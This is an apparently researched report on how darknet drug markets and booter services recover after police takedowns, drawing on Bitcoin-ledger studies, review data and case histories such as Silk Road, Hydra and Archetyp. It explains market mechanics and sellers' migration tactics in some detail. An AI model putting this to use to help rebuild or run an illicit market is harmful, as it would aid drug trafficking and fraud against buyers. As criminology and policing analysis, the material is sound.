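# AI coding assistance and the recovery of illicit online markets after takedowns

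## What is an illicit online market, and what does a takedown remove?

An illicit online market is a website or channel where many sellers offer illegal goods or services to many buyers under pseudonyms. The European Union's drugs agency, EMCDDA (2018), estimated that drugs account for around two thirds of the offers. Sellers also offer stolen card details, forged documents and malware. Researchers know darknet markets best. Users can reach these markets only through an anonymity network such as Tor, which relays traffic through several computers so that a website and its visitor do not learn each other's location. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency, usually Bitcoin or Monero. Monero hides the sender, the recipient and the amount.

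Silk Road, which opened in 2011, was the first darknet market to succeed on a large scale, and later operators copied its design. US authorities closed it in October 2013. Police have since closed many others, and operators have shut down even more themselves. On its data page *Drug supply: Dark Web*, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) puts the average life of a darknet market between 2010 and 2023 at one year and four months, but describes overall sales as rather resilient. If the trade continues after individual sites close, something that matters to buyers and sellers must outlast the sites.

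### One purchase, from login to commission

Incognito Market sold drugs from October 2020 until March 2024. A US federal judge sentenced its owner, Rui-Siang Lin, to 30 years in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *"Incognito Market" Owner Sentenced To 30 Years* (2026) describes the site in enough detail to trace a purchase through it.

The Incognito buyer opened the site in the Tor browser and logged in with a username and password. Markets rarely require much more. *A qualitative mapping of Darkweb marketplaces* (Georgoulias, Pedersen, Falch et al., 2021) examined 41 markets and found none that asked for an email address. Most instead gave users a recovery phrase in case they forgot their password. The buyer could then search thousands of listings, each from one seller who had registered and paid an admission fee.

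People who order drugs have to give their postal address to the seller, a stranger, so they encrypt the address with PGP. Each PGP user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to that user or check the user's signature, and a private key that only the user holds. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021), a paper on the value of reputation in darknet trade, notes that markets require sellers to post their public key, which ties every seller account to a specific key.

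Incognito's users kept cryptocurrency in accounts at the site's own "bank". On most markets, the payment for an order then goes into escrow, where the market or a third party holds it until the buyer confirms delivery. According to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017), the site checks that the buyer has the funds, the seller posts the goods in disguised packaging, and the buyer returns to mark the order complete, which releases the money. Buyers sometimes forget to do this, or pretend to forget, so markets also pay the seller automatically after a set time, which is 14 or 45 days in the examples that Georgoulias and colleagues give. A buyer whose parcel never came has to open a dispute before then, and the market's staff decide it. Established sellers can often skip escrow and take the money at once.

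After delivery the buyer can leave a review, which later buyers read before choosing a seller. The operators take a commission, which was 5% at Incognito and between 3% and 6% on most of the markets that Georgoulias and colleagues studied. Incognito handled more than 640,000 transactions worth over $105 million, so the average sale was about $165 and earned the market about $8. Total commission would be roughly $5.3 million, from which Lin had to pay for staff and servers. Prosecutors put his profits above $6 million, and the rest presumably came from admission fees and the deposits he stole at the end.

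### Who takes part, and what each risks

Operators own the site, set its rules and usually hold users' money. They also face the longest sentences. In May 2026 a court in St. Louis sentenced Alan Bill, who had admitted helping to run Kingdom Market, to 200 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Slovakian administrator of darknet market that sold drugs and stolen personal information* (2026). Operators can be arrested years after their market closes. The DEA's *German Citizen Charged with Laundering Funds Linked to Prominent Darknet Marketplace* (2026) announced the arrest of the suspected main administrator of Dream Market seven years after that market shut down.

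Moderators answer complaints and rule on disputes. They can receive long prison sentences even if they never handle drugs. Bryan Connor Herrell was sentenced to 11 years in prison for moderating disputes on AlphaBay, the leading market until police closed it in 2017 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Colorado Man Sentenced to 11 Years in Prison for Moderating Disputes*).

Sellers risk arrest, intercepted parcels and the loss of any balance they have on the site when it closes. Buyers can pay and receive nothing, or receive a more dangerous drug than the one they ordered. An undercover agent who ordered oxycodone on Incognito got fentanyl pills, and a 27-year-old from Arkansas died after taking pills from the site.

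Some forums are run independently of the markets. On Dread, which resembles Reddit, buyers compare sellers, market operators advertise and users report scams. Forum administrators don't hold buyers' money in escrow, but authorities can still seize sites connected to the trade. In 2019, US authorities seized DeepDotWeb, a news and link site, because its operators had conspired with markets.

### How markets close

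In a takedown, police may seize a market's servers or domains, arrest its operators, or both. In April 2022, police seized the servers of Hydra, a very large Russian-language market, and about €23 million in Bitcoin, but had difficulty identifying the people behind it (Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro, 2023, *Dark Ending*). TheRealDeal, a market for hacking tools and drugs, was forced to close by arrests among its team and later relaunched.

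Most closures don't involve police. In an exit scam, the operators disappear with the money they hold for users, as Empire Market's operators did in 2020 with around $30 million. In a voluntary closure, they announce the end, stop new orders and let users withdraw their funds, as Agora's operators did in 2015. Wang and colleagues' rough count of 21 major markets that closed between 2019 and 2022 included ten exit scams, six voluntary closures and five takedowns. Outside hackers also force some markets to close.

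These labels can be uncertain or disputed. Wang and colleagues classified Monopoly Market as a takedown based on a claim by one person who ran a directory of darknet sites, because no police force had commented. Authorities confirmed the seizure only in 2023. White House Market announced an orderly retirement in October 2021, but many users complained that they never got their coins back, and forum administrators marked the exit as dishonourable. According to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, visitors saw maintenance messages when Archetyp went offline in June 2025. They argued over whether the police or the administrators were responsible until a seizure banner on 16 June showed that it was the police. Users who don't know whether police seized a market or its administrators stole the money have little basis for judging a new site with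 the same name.

How a market closes also affects what its operators can do next. Operators who steal their users' money keep the code and the money but ruin their reputation. Those who close in an orderly way may keep their reputation too. The White House Market team, for example, opened a new market, DrugHub, in August 2023.

### What a takedown takes away

When police took down Archetyp, a dark web drug market, they targeted its infrastructure, moderators and top sellers in raids across five countries and arrested the alleged administrator at his home in Barcelona, according to The Record's *Police dismantle Archetyp dark web drug market, arrest administrator*. They also seized assets worth about €7.8 million. *Darknet Trading Platform 'Archetyp Market' Shut Down* (Riehle, 2025) reports that the market had around 3,200 sellers and more than 600,000 users, and that police made eight arrests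 during the action week. The site lost its servers, address and senior staff, but nearly all of its sellers remained free.

Users lose money when police seize a market's wallet, because it holds their deposits and the payments for open orders. Some markets limit these losses with multisignature escrow, in which two of the three parties (buyer, seller and market) must sign before a payment moves. This lets the buyer and seller settle without the market.

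User data seized in a takedown can lead to arrests later. Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, led to 354 arrests. Zorz (2026) reports in *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* that investigators targeted people who had traded on five markets already offline, including Archetyp. An earlier operation, RapTor, made 270 arrests with the help of intelligence from previous takedowns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Dark Web Sting Sees 270 Arrested*. The risk of arrest for any one user still looks small. Even if everyone arrested in TorNado had used Archetyp, that would be one arrest for about every 1,700 accounts on the market. The risk for sellers is certainly higher, because there are far fewer of them than buyers and police put more effort into catching them.

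A takedown also reduces confidence in the closed market and in anyone who claims to be its successor. This loss is the hardest to measure.

### What survives it

Seizing a market's server leaves sellers with their drugs, at least until investigators work through the seized records and reach their homes. The TorNado operation alone seized more than 5.7 metric tons of drugs, according to *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests* (King, 2026). Sellers also keep their private PGP keys on their own machines, so they can sign a message elsewhere to prove they are the same seller. Georgoulias and colleagues found that in most cases a seller's record on a seized market still counted towards verification on other markets. Morgenthaler and Childs, writing for Griffith University, describe new markets that welcome established sellers as "refugees" and waive their joining fees.

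Contacts and forums survive a takedown because they were never part of the market. Morgenthaler and Childs argue that policing neglects this. They see the storefront as only one part of a community that shares tutorials and helps its members adapt, and they argue that closures strengthen the ties among its members.

Copies of the code may also survive if an operator or developer kept one away from the seized machines. A copy does not restore the old market's reputation. Utopia, which opened in February 2014, was based on an earlier market, Black Market Reloaded, and Dutch police closed it after eight days. Georgoulias and colleagues also describe fraudsters who respond to a seizure by imitating the lost site to rob returning users. Careful users can tell the real site from an imitation by checking that its address was signed with the market's private key. The signature is little help if the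 police also have that key, or if users suspect they do.

### Three ways to recover

People who say that a market "came back" can mean different things. Trade recovery is the return of total trade, across all markets, to its level before a closure. Site recovery is the reopening of the closed market, or of a successor using its name. For example, Silk Road 3.0 appeared 35 days after Silk Road 2.0 closed, according to the EMCDDA's timeline. Customer return is the share of former users or traffic that a reopened site regains.

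An invented example shows how much measures of recovery can differ. Three markets sell a total of $20 million of drugs a month: Harbour $10 million, Lantern $6 million and Quarry $4 million. Police seize Harbour in March, and in April somebody opens a site with its name and design. By June, total sales are again $20 million a month, with Lantern selling $12 million, Quarry $7.5 million and the new Harbour $0.5 million. Of the old Harbour's 50,000 active buyers, 3,000 have moved to the new site.

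| Measure | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Trade recovery | Complete after three months ($20 million a month again) |
| Site recovery | Complete after one month |
| Customer return | 6% after three months |

One could fairly call the operation a success against Harbour but a failure against the trade. The site and its customer base can also recover while the trade does not. Suppose that 80% of Harbour's buyers return to the new site, but police have used the seized records to arrest its largest sellers, and total trade stays at $14 million.

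### The step that sets the pace

The binding constraint on a market's recovery is the step that most limits its speed, so speeding up other steps changes little. For example, if rebuilding a market takes 30 days and buyers and sellers then need another 120 days to return in large numbers, a tool that cuts rebuilding to 3 days shortens recovery from 150 days to 123, or by 18%. Even instant coding would shorten it by only 20%. If rebuilding took 120 days and the return took 30, the same tenfold speedup in coding would shorten recovery by 72%.

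An AI coding assistant is a language-model tool that writes, edits or runs code. Early versions suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. As of the end of 2026, the strongest assistants work as agents that take a request in plain language, read the existing files, write the code, run and test it, and fix much of what fails. They often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. People with little training can use them to produce working software without inspecting the code closely, a practice known as vibe coding, but may miss mistakes that a professional would catch. Much of what the Incognito buyer used (accounts, listings, balances, reviews) is ordinary web-shop software, which these tools write well.

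Whether AI coding assistance speeds up recovery depends on whether writing code is the slowest step. There is some reason to think technical skill has held markets back. Prosecutors said Lin's "sophisticated computer coding abilities" helped Incognito grow to more than 400,000 buyer accounts, and the owner of Black Market Reloaded took his site offline in late 2013 because he could not manage the influx of new customers after other markets closed. But in the invented case, Lantern and Quarry took over most of Harbour's trade without anybody building a new site. Where rivals with spare capacity are already open, trade may need hardly any new code to recover. Anyone trying to bring back a seized site and its users does need code, and must also convince those users that they are neither thieves nor police.

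## How quickly did trade recover after past takedowns?

Estimates of how fast darknet trade recovers from a closure range from a few days to several months. They vary partly because some closures did far more damage than others, and partly because of how researchers measure trade. Researchers cannot see a market's order book while the site is running, so they rely on payments on the public Bitcoin ledger, buyers' reviews, and the names sellers use.

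### Twenty-four closures on the Bitcoin ledger

*Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest measurement. It covers payments to and from 31 markets between June 2011 and July 2019, using data on 133 million Bitcoin transactions among 38 million users, about 8.4 million of whom dealt directly with a market. Twenty-four of the markets closed during the period, twelve in exit scams, nine in police raids and three voluntarily.

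The public Bitcoin ledger lists addresses rather than people, and one person can use many addresses. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company that employed three of the researchers, grouped the addresses into users. The team gives two of the grouping rules in the 2019 preprint. First, if a payment draws on several addresses at once, one person presumably controls them all. Second, because Bitcoin always spends the full contents of an address, any change goes to a new address that also belongs to the payer. Nobody has a list of true owners to check the grouping against. Chainalysis also leaves an address unnamed if it fails any of the conditions, so the totals miss some of the trade.

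ElBahrawy and colleagues found that total trade dropped after each closure and recovered within 9 days on average, with a median of 3 days. They dated the recovery with moving average convergence divergence (MACD), an indicator that stock traders use. The MACD is a 12-week running average of weekly trade minus a 26-week one, both weighted towards recent weeks. It turns negative when trade falls because the shorter average reacts sooner. Subtracting a nine-week average of the MACD from the MACD gives a series called the histogram, which falls when trade is losing momentum. The team counted an upward turn in the histogram after a closure as recovery.

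An upward turn in the histogram does not by itself show that trade recovered. Suppose weekly trade halves from $20 million to $10 million and stays there. With the usual weights, the histogram reaches its lowest point in the fourth week and then rises, although trade has not recovered at all. In the real data the histogram turned upward sooner, which fits some recovery in trade but does not show how much.

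The average also gives every closure the same weight. AlphaBay sent and received more than $1.1 billion over its lifetime, while House of Lions, another of the 24, handled $1,724. Six of the closed markets handled less than $2 million each, so losing one of them could hardly have affected the total. Some closures also came too close together to count as separate shocks. Three happened on the same day in November 2014, and House of Lions closed a week after AlphaBay. The nine-day figure is best read as evidence that the trade as a whole rarely kept falling sharply for long.

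### Who moved, and where

Five days after a closure, the number of returning users was at 85% of its closure-day level, taking the median across closures. Returning users are people active on a given day who had also been active in the week before. The team counted them instead of all users because about 38% of users made only a single transaction, so a plain headcount would exaggerate the losses. In the preprint, they describe the result as 85% of the expected returning users trading on another market.

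That wording is stronger than the definition supports, since the count appears to include users of markets that stayed open, who never had to move. If a closed market had held 30% of all returning users and only half of them had moved to another market, the value would also be 0.85. The figure is good evidence that activity across the markets held up, but weaker evidence about the customers of the market that closed.

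ElBahrawy and colleagues defined a migrant as a user of the closed market who began trading on another existing market after the closure. In the first week, an average of 66.1% of migrants (give or take 16.1 points) went to the same market, and only 4% went to more than one. That market's share of all trade began to rise after two days and levelled off after about six at 27%, more than double its earlier share. The runner-up's share rose from 5% to 8.7%.

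Migrants' top destination was usually a big market but often not the biggest. Excluding Russian-language markets, which few English-speaking users would choose, it was the largest market by volume after 41% of closures. The top destination was always among the three markets that shared the most users with the closed one. Migrants seem to have gone where people they already dealt with were, which saved each of them from judging a site alone.

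Users who moved to another market were also heavier traders. The median migrant had exchanged $3,883 in Bitcoin across all dealings in the dataset, ten times as much as the median user who stopped. On the closed market alone, the median was $263 for migrants and $74 for those who stopped. This is why sales can recover even when many customers don't return. A closure seems to drive away occasional buyers, some perhaps permanently, while the people who account for most of the money find another site within days.

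### Silk Road and Operation Onymous

Reviews show a slower recovery than payments do. Markets such as Silk Road and Agora required buyers to review each order, so researchers could estimate sales by multiplying the number of reviews by the listed price. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, copied the pages of 35 markets a total of 1,908 times and estimated sales on 16 of them. They counted each review as one unit, even if the buyer had ordered more, so their totals are minimums. They also discarded absurd prices, which sellers often set when they run out of stock to avoid deleting the listing and losing its reviews. The two wrote their analysis code separately, and their totals always differed by less than 10%.

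Silk Road was selling around $300,000 a day in 2013 before the FBI closed it on 2 October. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) cites earlier research showing that, in the next six weeks, the number of sellers doubled on Black Market Reloaded and more than quadrupled on Sheep Marketplace, its nearest rivals. Soska and Christin believe that the two sites together made up for the loss of Silk Road, although they had no usable sales data for Sheep. Both sites closed in late November, Sheep apparently in an exit scam. Several new markets then opened and failed, but by late January 2014 total sales were far above Silk Road's old level. Trade therefore took between a few weeks and four months to recover, depending on how much Sheep was selling.

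In Operation Onymous, on 5 November 2014, police from 16 European countries and the United States arrested 17 people and closed Silk Road 2.0 and a number of smaller markets. Agora and Evolution, two of the largest markets, stayed open. Soska and Christin found that buyers moved to those two markets immediately, and that total sales were back to more than half their former level within weeks. Their data from February 2015 onward are too sparse to show how sales changed after that.

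Décary-Hétu and Giommoni followed the same operation for longer, using copies of five markets' pages that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen collected between January 2014 and March 2015. Sales, measured by the weekly number of reviews, fell for nine weeks, from 3 November to 29 December, and then climbed well past their old level. Two months after the operation, they appeared to be about twice as high as before it. The Bitcoin study includes this operation in its nine-day average, but the setback looks more like nine weeks when researchers count purchases. Branwen's copies were irregular and incomplete, with zero to four in a given week, so Décary-Hétu and Giommoni relied on long-run trends instead of formal tests. Still, missing pages can't easily explain a nine-week drop. Prices hardly moved during that time, which suggests that the remaining sellers had enough stock to meet demand.

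Total sales recovered after Onymous, even though few sellers who had traded only on the closed markets were seen selling on Agora or Evolution afterwards. Four weeks later, 6% of them were selling there, and 8% after twelve weeks. Among sellers who already had an account on a surviving market as well as a closed one, 86% were still selling after four weeks. Some of the 92% not seen after twelve weeks may have returned under new names (police now held records of the old ones), moved to smaller markets, or gone back to selling in person. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni could not distinguish between these possibilities. Buyers placed their orders with fewer sellers for a while, probably those they trusted most.

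Judging by what people bought, confidence took somewhat longer to recover than sales. Soska and Christin found that cannabis, which carries lighter penalties, rose to as much as half of all sales after a takedown or a large scam, and that the usual mix of drugs returned after two to three months. After AlphaBay and Hansa closed in July 2017, total trade returned to its previous level in under a month, according to an analysis of buyer reviews published by the University of Sydney (2017).

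### Sellers with a shop on several markets

The 86% figure suggests that trade also recovers quickly because some users already traded on both the closed market and its replacement. They only have to shift their business to an account they already hold. ElBahrawy and colleagues deliberately did not count these users as migrants in their Bitcoin study. *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces through Bitcoin transaction networks*, a later analysis of 40 million Bitcoin transactions, calls them "multihomers" and links them to the trade's ability to absorb shocks.

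Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues (2022), in *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*, tracked sellers moving between markets around the time of a police operation. They collected 221,094 listings by 979 sellers on 17 markets that dealt in stolen card details, forged documents and similar goods, from mid-November 2020 to early February 2021. During that period, on 11 January, police seized DarkMarket, then one of the largest darknet markets. The researchers linked one market to another whenever a seller who had listed goods on the first began listing on the second, and compared the month before the seizure with the month after.

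Sellers moved between 95 of the 272 possible ordered pairs of markets before the seizure and 122 afterwards. Arriving sellers also spread over more markets than before, whereas the Bitcoin users had crowded onto one. This may be because sellers want to be wherever buyers might turn up, while a buyer needs only one working site.

Ouellet and colleagues also modelled which pairs of markets sellers moved between, allowing for how many sellers each market had and how its prices had changed. Moves along a route in the previous four weeks predicted moves along the same route in the next four, both before and after the seizure. The researchers had expected sellers to rely more on one another's choices after the seizure, but the effect did not get stronger. One seller told them of having "plenty of backup storefronts already active", which would explain why the seizure did not change the pattern,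 although only two of the 360 sellers they approached answered any interview questions.

Ouellet and colleagues counted listings, not sales, and a new link can mean that a seller expanded rather than fled. They matched sellers by exact name, so they lost track of anyone who changed names. They also lacked a full copy of DarkMarket for its last three weeks. The study does give some idea of how much of the preparation sellers do in advance.

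### The weeks after Archetyp

Archetyp's closure in June 2025 is another example of this preparation, and of how the rush to a new market can go wrong. Fares, writing for the Global Initiative, traced what users did after the seizure banner appeared.

Within hours of the Archetyp takedown, sellers were back on forums with PGP-signed proof of identity, telling customers that they would keep trading. People first gathered on Dread, and also arranged their moves over encrypted messaging services. Within 48 hours, scammers had opened a fake "Archetyp V2", and others were posing as well-known sellers to collect money from people hoping for refunds. Most of the early traffic went to two existing markets, Abacus and TorZon.

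Abacus had been running since 2021 and was the largest Western market that accepted Bitcoin. Its best month was June, with $6.3 million in sales, according to *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* by TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments. By the end of June users could not withdraw their money. The administrator, who went by "Vito", blamed the influx of Archetyp users and a denial-of-service attack, but few people believed this. Deposits averaged $230,000 a day up to 27 June and $13,000 a day from 28 June to 10 July. On 28 June more than $320,000 left the wallet that received users' deposits, Cyber Daily reported. The site went offline in early July.

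Dread's administrator suspected an exit scam because users' funds had been locked for a day before Abacus's servers went down. TRM Labs also thought an exit scam was likely but did not rule out a secret police seizure. It suggests that the migration from Archetyp, which had kept the trade going, gave Abacus's operators a reason to leave by making the site the obvious next target for police. Users who moved from Archetyp to Abacus lost two markets in about a month, and possibly their deposits on both.

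Fares and TRM Labs establish how quickly people moved, but not how much of Archetyp's trade resumed. The site had turned over at least €250 million in five years, or about €4 million a month. Morgenthaler and Childs note that it required payment in Monero. Neither its sales nor their loss would therefore appear on the Bitcoin ledger.

### Hydra, the slow case

On 5 April 2022, German and US authorities closed Hydra, a Russian-language market that had taken 93.3% of all the money paid to darknet markets that year. (It was unrelated to the small English-language Hydra that police had closed in Operation Onymous.) Chainalysis, in *How Darknet Markets and Fraud Shops Fought for Users*, estimated that average daily revenue across all markets fell from $4.2 million just before the closure to $447,000 just after, a drop of 89%. Revenue rose slowly in the second half of 2022 but did not return to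 its former level. The year's total was $1.5 billion, down from $3.1 billion in 2021. Some of that decline may have begun before the closure, because the 2021 total averages about $8.5 million a day, twice the rate just before Hydra closed.

Hydra's first successor, OMG!OMG! Market, was already open when Hydra closed. It had existed since July 2020 but had taken in so little money that it looked like one person's private operation. Almost immediately after the closure, OMG began receiving large sums, more than half from Hydra's former users, and by 23 April it had 65.2% of the remaining market. After a denial-of-service attack hit OMG in June, users moved to two rivals, Mega and Blacksprut. Blacksprut reached 68.5% of the market in November, then lost share after hackers broke in. Some sellers set up their own shops, whose revenue rose when market revenue fell and shrank from June as the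 markets recovered.

Chainalysis suspects that Hydra's administrators may have been involved in OMG. Both sites sent money to the same group of accounts at a Russian-linked exchange, and on both, sellers hid the drugs and sent buyers coordinates and a photo. The company acknowledges that this evidence is circumstantial. If the suspicion is right, somebody had built Hydra's replacement nearly two years before the police takedown.

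By 2024, Hydra's Russian-language successors accounted for more than 97% of worldwide darknet drug revenue, according to TRM Labs' *Europol Leads International Takedown of Longest Running Darknet Market Archetyp* (2025). So at least a large part of Hydra's trade came back, but recovery took far longer than in any of the English-language cases.

### Trade in 2025, and what the totals leave out

The latest annual estimates, published in early 2026, cover 2025. Chainalysis estimated that nearly $2.6 billion in cryptocurrency went to darknet markets and drug sellers, a modest rise on the year before, according to a summary by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. CybersecAsia, reporting on the same estimate, adds that many markets coped with police action by moving to other platforms. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) estimates that payments to darknet markets grew 20%.

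Last year's total is still about a sixth lower than Chainalysis's own figure of $3.1 billion for 2021, so by a strict reading, the trade has not fully recovered from the loss of Hydra. The comparison is rough, because the 2021 figure includes shops that sell stolen card data and the 2025 figure includes individual drug sellers. Blockchain companies also tend to raise their estimates for past years as they identify more addresses.

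Monero is a bigger problem because TRM Labs bases its totals on five blockchains that don't include Monero's. When it studied Abacus, the company estimated that Monero typically makes up between two thirds and three quarters of sales. At that share, Abacus's $100 million in Bitcoin sales would imply total sales of $300 million to $400 million. Nearly half of the markets that opened in 2024 accepted only Monero, up from just over a third in 2023.

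Bitcoin payment data can understate or overstate trade after a takedown. If buyers respond to a police operation by switching to Monero, Bitcoin payments fall even if trade does not. If customers of a Monero-only market move to one that also takes Bitcoin, as some of Archetyp's may have done, Bitcoin payments can rise without any growth in trade. The 24 closures in the ElBahrawy study date from years when every darknet market accepted Bitcoin, so the distortion was smaller then. The team still recorded a decline in total volume from the end of 2018, and Bitcoin payments alone cannot establish whether trade was shrinking or moving to another currency.

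Some trade also bypasses the markets. In *Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces*, Nadini, Bracci and colleagues (2022) examined 31 million Bitcoin transactions among the users of 40 markets. They found that half of the users also traded directly with each other, and that this trade exceeded the markets' own volume. Some of these payments may not be for drugs. But regular customers who already pay their seller directly can keep buying through a takedown, and market totals would miss those sales.

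World totals are a poor guide to English-language markets. TRM Labs estimated online drug sales at roughly $2.4 billion in 2024. If Russian-language sites take 97% of that, all the others share about $70 million a year in traceable payments, so police could close every one of them and the total would barely change.

### Police closures compared with exit scams

Police were responsible for fewer than half of the 24 closures in the Bitcoin study, so the nine-day average reflects exit scams at least as much as takedowns. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that users who moved to another market chose it in the same way whatever the cause of the closure. They did not publish separate recovery times for scams and raids, and left other differences between the two to future research. The recorded causes are also uncertain. The preprint's list of markets has ten raids and eleven scams, but its text gives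 nine and twelve. The list classes Pandora, which disappeared on the day of Operation Onymous, as a police closure, while Soska and Christin recorded it as a suspected fraud.

In February 2014, a large theft at Silk Road 2.0 took users' money, and sales there fell until April, but Soska and Christin saw no effect on its competitors. After the police operation Onymous that November, sales also dropped on Agora and Evolution, which police had left alone, and fewer new sellers signed up there for about two months. A police operation can make customers wary of every site, while a theft gives them a reason to leave only one. These two cases suggest, but cannot prove, that an average across all kinds of closure understates how long a police operation depresses trade.

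### Which sites took over the trade

| Closure | Time for total trade to recover | Where the trade went | Open before the closure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road, October 2013 | Up to four months (Soska and Christin) | Black Market Reloaded and Sheep, later Silk Road 2.0, Pandora, Agora and Evolution | Only Black Market Reloaded and Sheep |
| Operation Onymous, November 2014 | Nine weeks (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni) | Agora and Evolution | Yes |
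| AlphaBay and Hansa, July 2017 | Under a month (University of Sydney) | Other markets, including Dream Market | Yes |
| Hydra, April 2022 | Incomplete at the end of 2022 (Chainalysis) | OMG, later Mega and Blacksprut | OMG, yes |
| Archetyp, June 2025 | Not measured | Abacus and TorZon | Yes |

In most of these cases, trade recovered by moving to markets that were already running, which needed no new code. The Bitcoin study is consistent with this pattern but doesn't prove it, because ElBahrawy and colleagues counted only moves to markets that existed at the time of the closure. The speed of the moves is stronger evidence. The favoured market gained nearly all of its extra share within six days, which left little time to build a new site and persuade strangers to deposit money in it.

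Silk Road is the exception. It had a near monopoly, and its two main rivals were gone within two months, so the growth of early 2014 took place on sites that opened after the takedown. Silk Road 2.0 opened on 6 November 2013, five weeks after the original closed. Building a market faster might have shortened that recovery by some weeks.

Hydra had an even larger share of its trade. OMG was already online as an alternative when Hydra went down, but total revenue still fell by 89% and stayed low for months. Buyers and sellers had to find the new site, decide that it was safe and meet each other there. An attack did cause OMG technical trouble, but not until June, two months into the slump.

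New sites still matter over a longer period because darknet markets last little more than a year on average. Without new ones, the existing rivals would soon be gone, and the next closure would look more like Silk Road's. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that the number of active markets had stayed fairly stable since 2014 only because new ones kept opening. But TRM Labs counted 42% fewer new markets in 2024 than in 2023. It describes most of the new Western ones as low-effort sites, built from scripts and full of security flaws, whose operators plan to take some quick money and disappear.

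## When a seized site is rebuilt, do its users return?

After most takedowns, buyers and sellers moved to sites that were already open. In a few cases, someone reopened the closed site under its old name. These cases let us separate how quickly a site can be rebuilt from whether its users are willing to return, because anyone who stays away after it reopens must have a reason other than the site being down.

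The best evidence comes from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. Booters operate on the ordinary web, where researchers can estimate visits, and police have closed dozens of them in one day and then closed some of the same ones again. A booter isn't an illicit online market in the strict sense, because it has a single seller and needs no escrow or reviews. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, customers need little technical skill, and police believe that most of them are minors.

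### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) and Dutch police, seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. US authorities charged six people, and the NCA arrested an 18-year-old. In May 2023 the FBI seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters. Ten of the 13 were new addresses for services whose domains it had seized in December, according to Krebs on Security (2023), a cybercrime news site.

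In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) followed both operations. Some of the researchers had worked with the police beforehand, testing the booters every week and ranking them by number of attacks. They also hosted the notice that replaced the seized sites, so they could log requests to those sites, which totalled 20.7 million by the end of July 2023. For traffic before the seizures and to the reopened sites, they used estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company. These were lower than the researchers' own counts but rose and fell with them (a correlation of 0.81). The researchers judged the operation's effect short-lived, though their close work with the police could have tempted them to overstate it.

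### Back online within days

Of the 48 booters hit in December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. A few took much longer, which raised the average to 66 hours. Most kept nearly the same name and changed only the ending of the address. All 11 booters hit in May returned, with a median of 42 hours. Operators waited longer that time before registering a new domain, but the median time to get the site working on it fell from eight hours to two, and to one hour for the nine booters that police hit in both operations. Vu and colleagues think these operators were better prepared by then.

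Sites that returned within hours came back too quickly to have been built from nothing. Police had seized domain names, so an operator who still had a server and the code needed little more than a new address, and some kept spare domains. Faster coding could have saved these operators a few hours at most.

The other 23 booters never came back, and a lack of software doesn't seem to explain it. Two of their operators openly gave up, offering their domains and source code for sale or looking for freelance programming work. One who was looking for work listed six programming languages. Another message, posted the day after the seizures, called the income risky and unsustainable. The remaining operators quit without explanation.

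### How many visitors followed

Before December, the seized domains drew between 20,000 and 25,000 visits a day. Traffic to the replacement domains levelled off at roughly 5,000 a day after two weeks. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90%, although the rounded figures work out to 75 to 80%.

That loss is for the whole group, including the 23 booters that never reopened. If the 25 that did reopen had attracted half of the old traffic, they used to get 10,000 to 12,500 visits a day, and 5,000 would be 40 to 50% of that. If they had attracted nearly all of it, 5,000 would be 20 to 25%. A reasonable range for customer return is therefore a fifth to a half. Any new customers would make the true share of returning users lower, because Similarweb's visit counts don't separate the two. Even at the top of the range, a service that had been offline for about a day lost half of its traffic.

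Sites that police seized a second time did worse, as their third addresses drew very few visitors and then almost none. Traffic to the addresses that booters had adopted after December dropped by 70% in May but recovered within two weeks. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign of a smaller, more committed group of users. Some of those visits may have gone to a police notice, since about a third of these addresses had just been seized.

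The log of visits to the police notice gives some idea of where the others could have gone. It recorded 653,107 internet addresses, about a quarter of which were used to visit more than one seized booter, so at least that many visitors already knew of an alternative.

### Attacks recovered anyway

Nobody measured booters' total sales, so Vu and colleagues used the number of attacks as a proxy. They compared four counts because each covers only part of the world's attacks.

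| Source | Attacks it counts | Before, per week | After, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, decoy servers run from Cambridge | Attacks bounced off misconfigured machines | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot, 21 decoy servers in nine countries | The same kind | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| NETSCOUT, a network security company | Alerts from its customers for attacks using UDP, the protocol that booters usually exploit | 100,000 | 70,000 |
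| Booters' own websites | All attacks the operators reported | 55 million | 45 million |

All four counts fell by a statistically significant amount after December 2022, but the decline lasted at most about six weeks. By February the Hopscotch count had passed its previous level. None of the four fell significantly after the seizures of May 2023.

Even six weeks may be an overestimate of the effect. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four counts had dropped significantly in December 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers' statistical model accounts for seasonal patterns and long-term trends, but it used only two years of data, which include few Christmases. They call their estimate an upper bound.

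A booter can reopen within days but lose many of its customers. Attacks can still recover fully, because those customers can buy from other booters. A teenager who loses access to one booter on Wednesday and pays another on Saturday is a lost customer for the first, but the weekly number of attacks stays the same.

Much of the supply also remained. The two biggest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both operations. Small new booters opened, but none gained a large share. After police seized 15 domains in an earlier operation in December 2018, the large surviving booters had instead absorbed the closed sites' customers.

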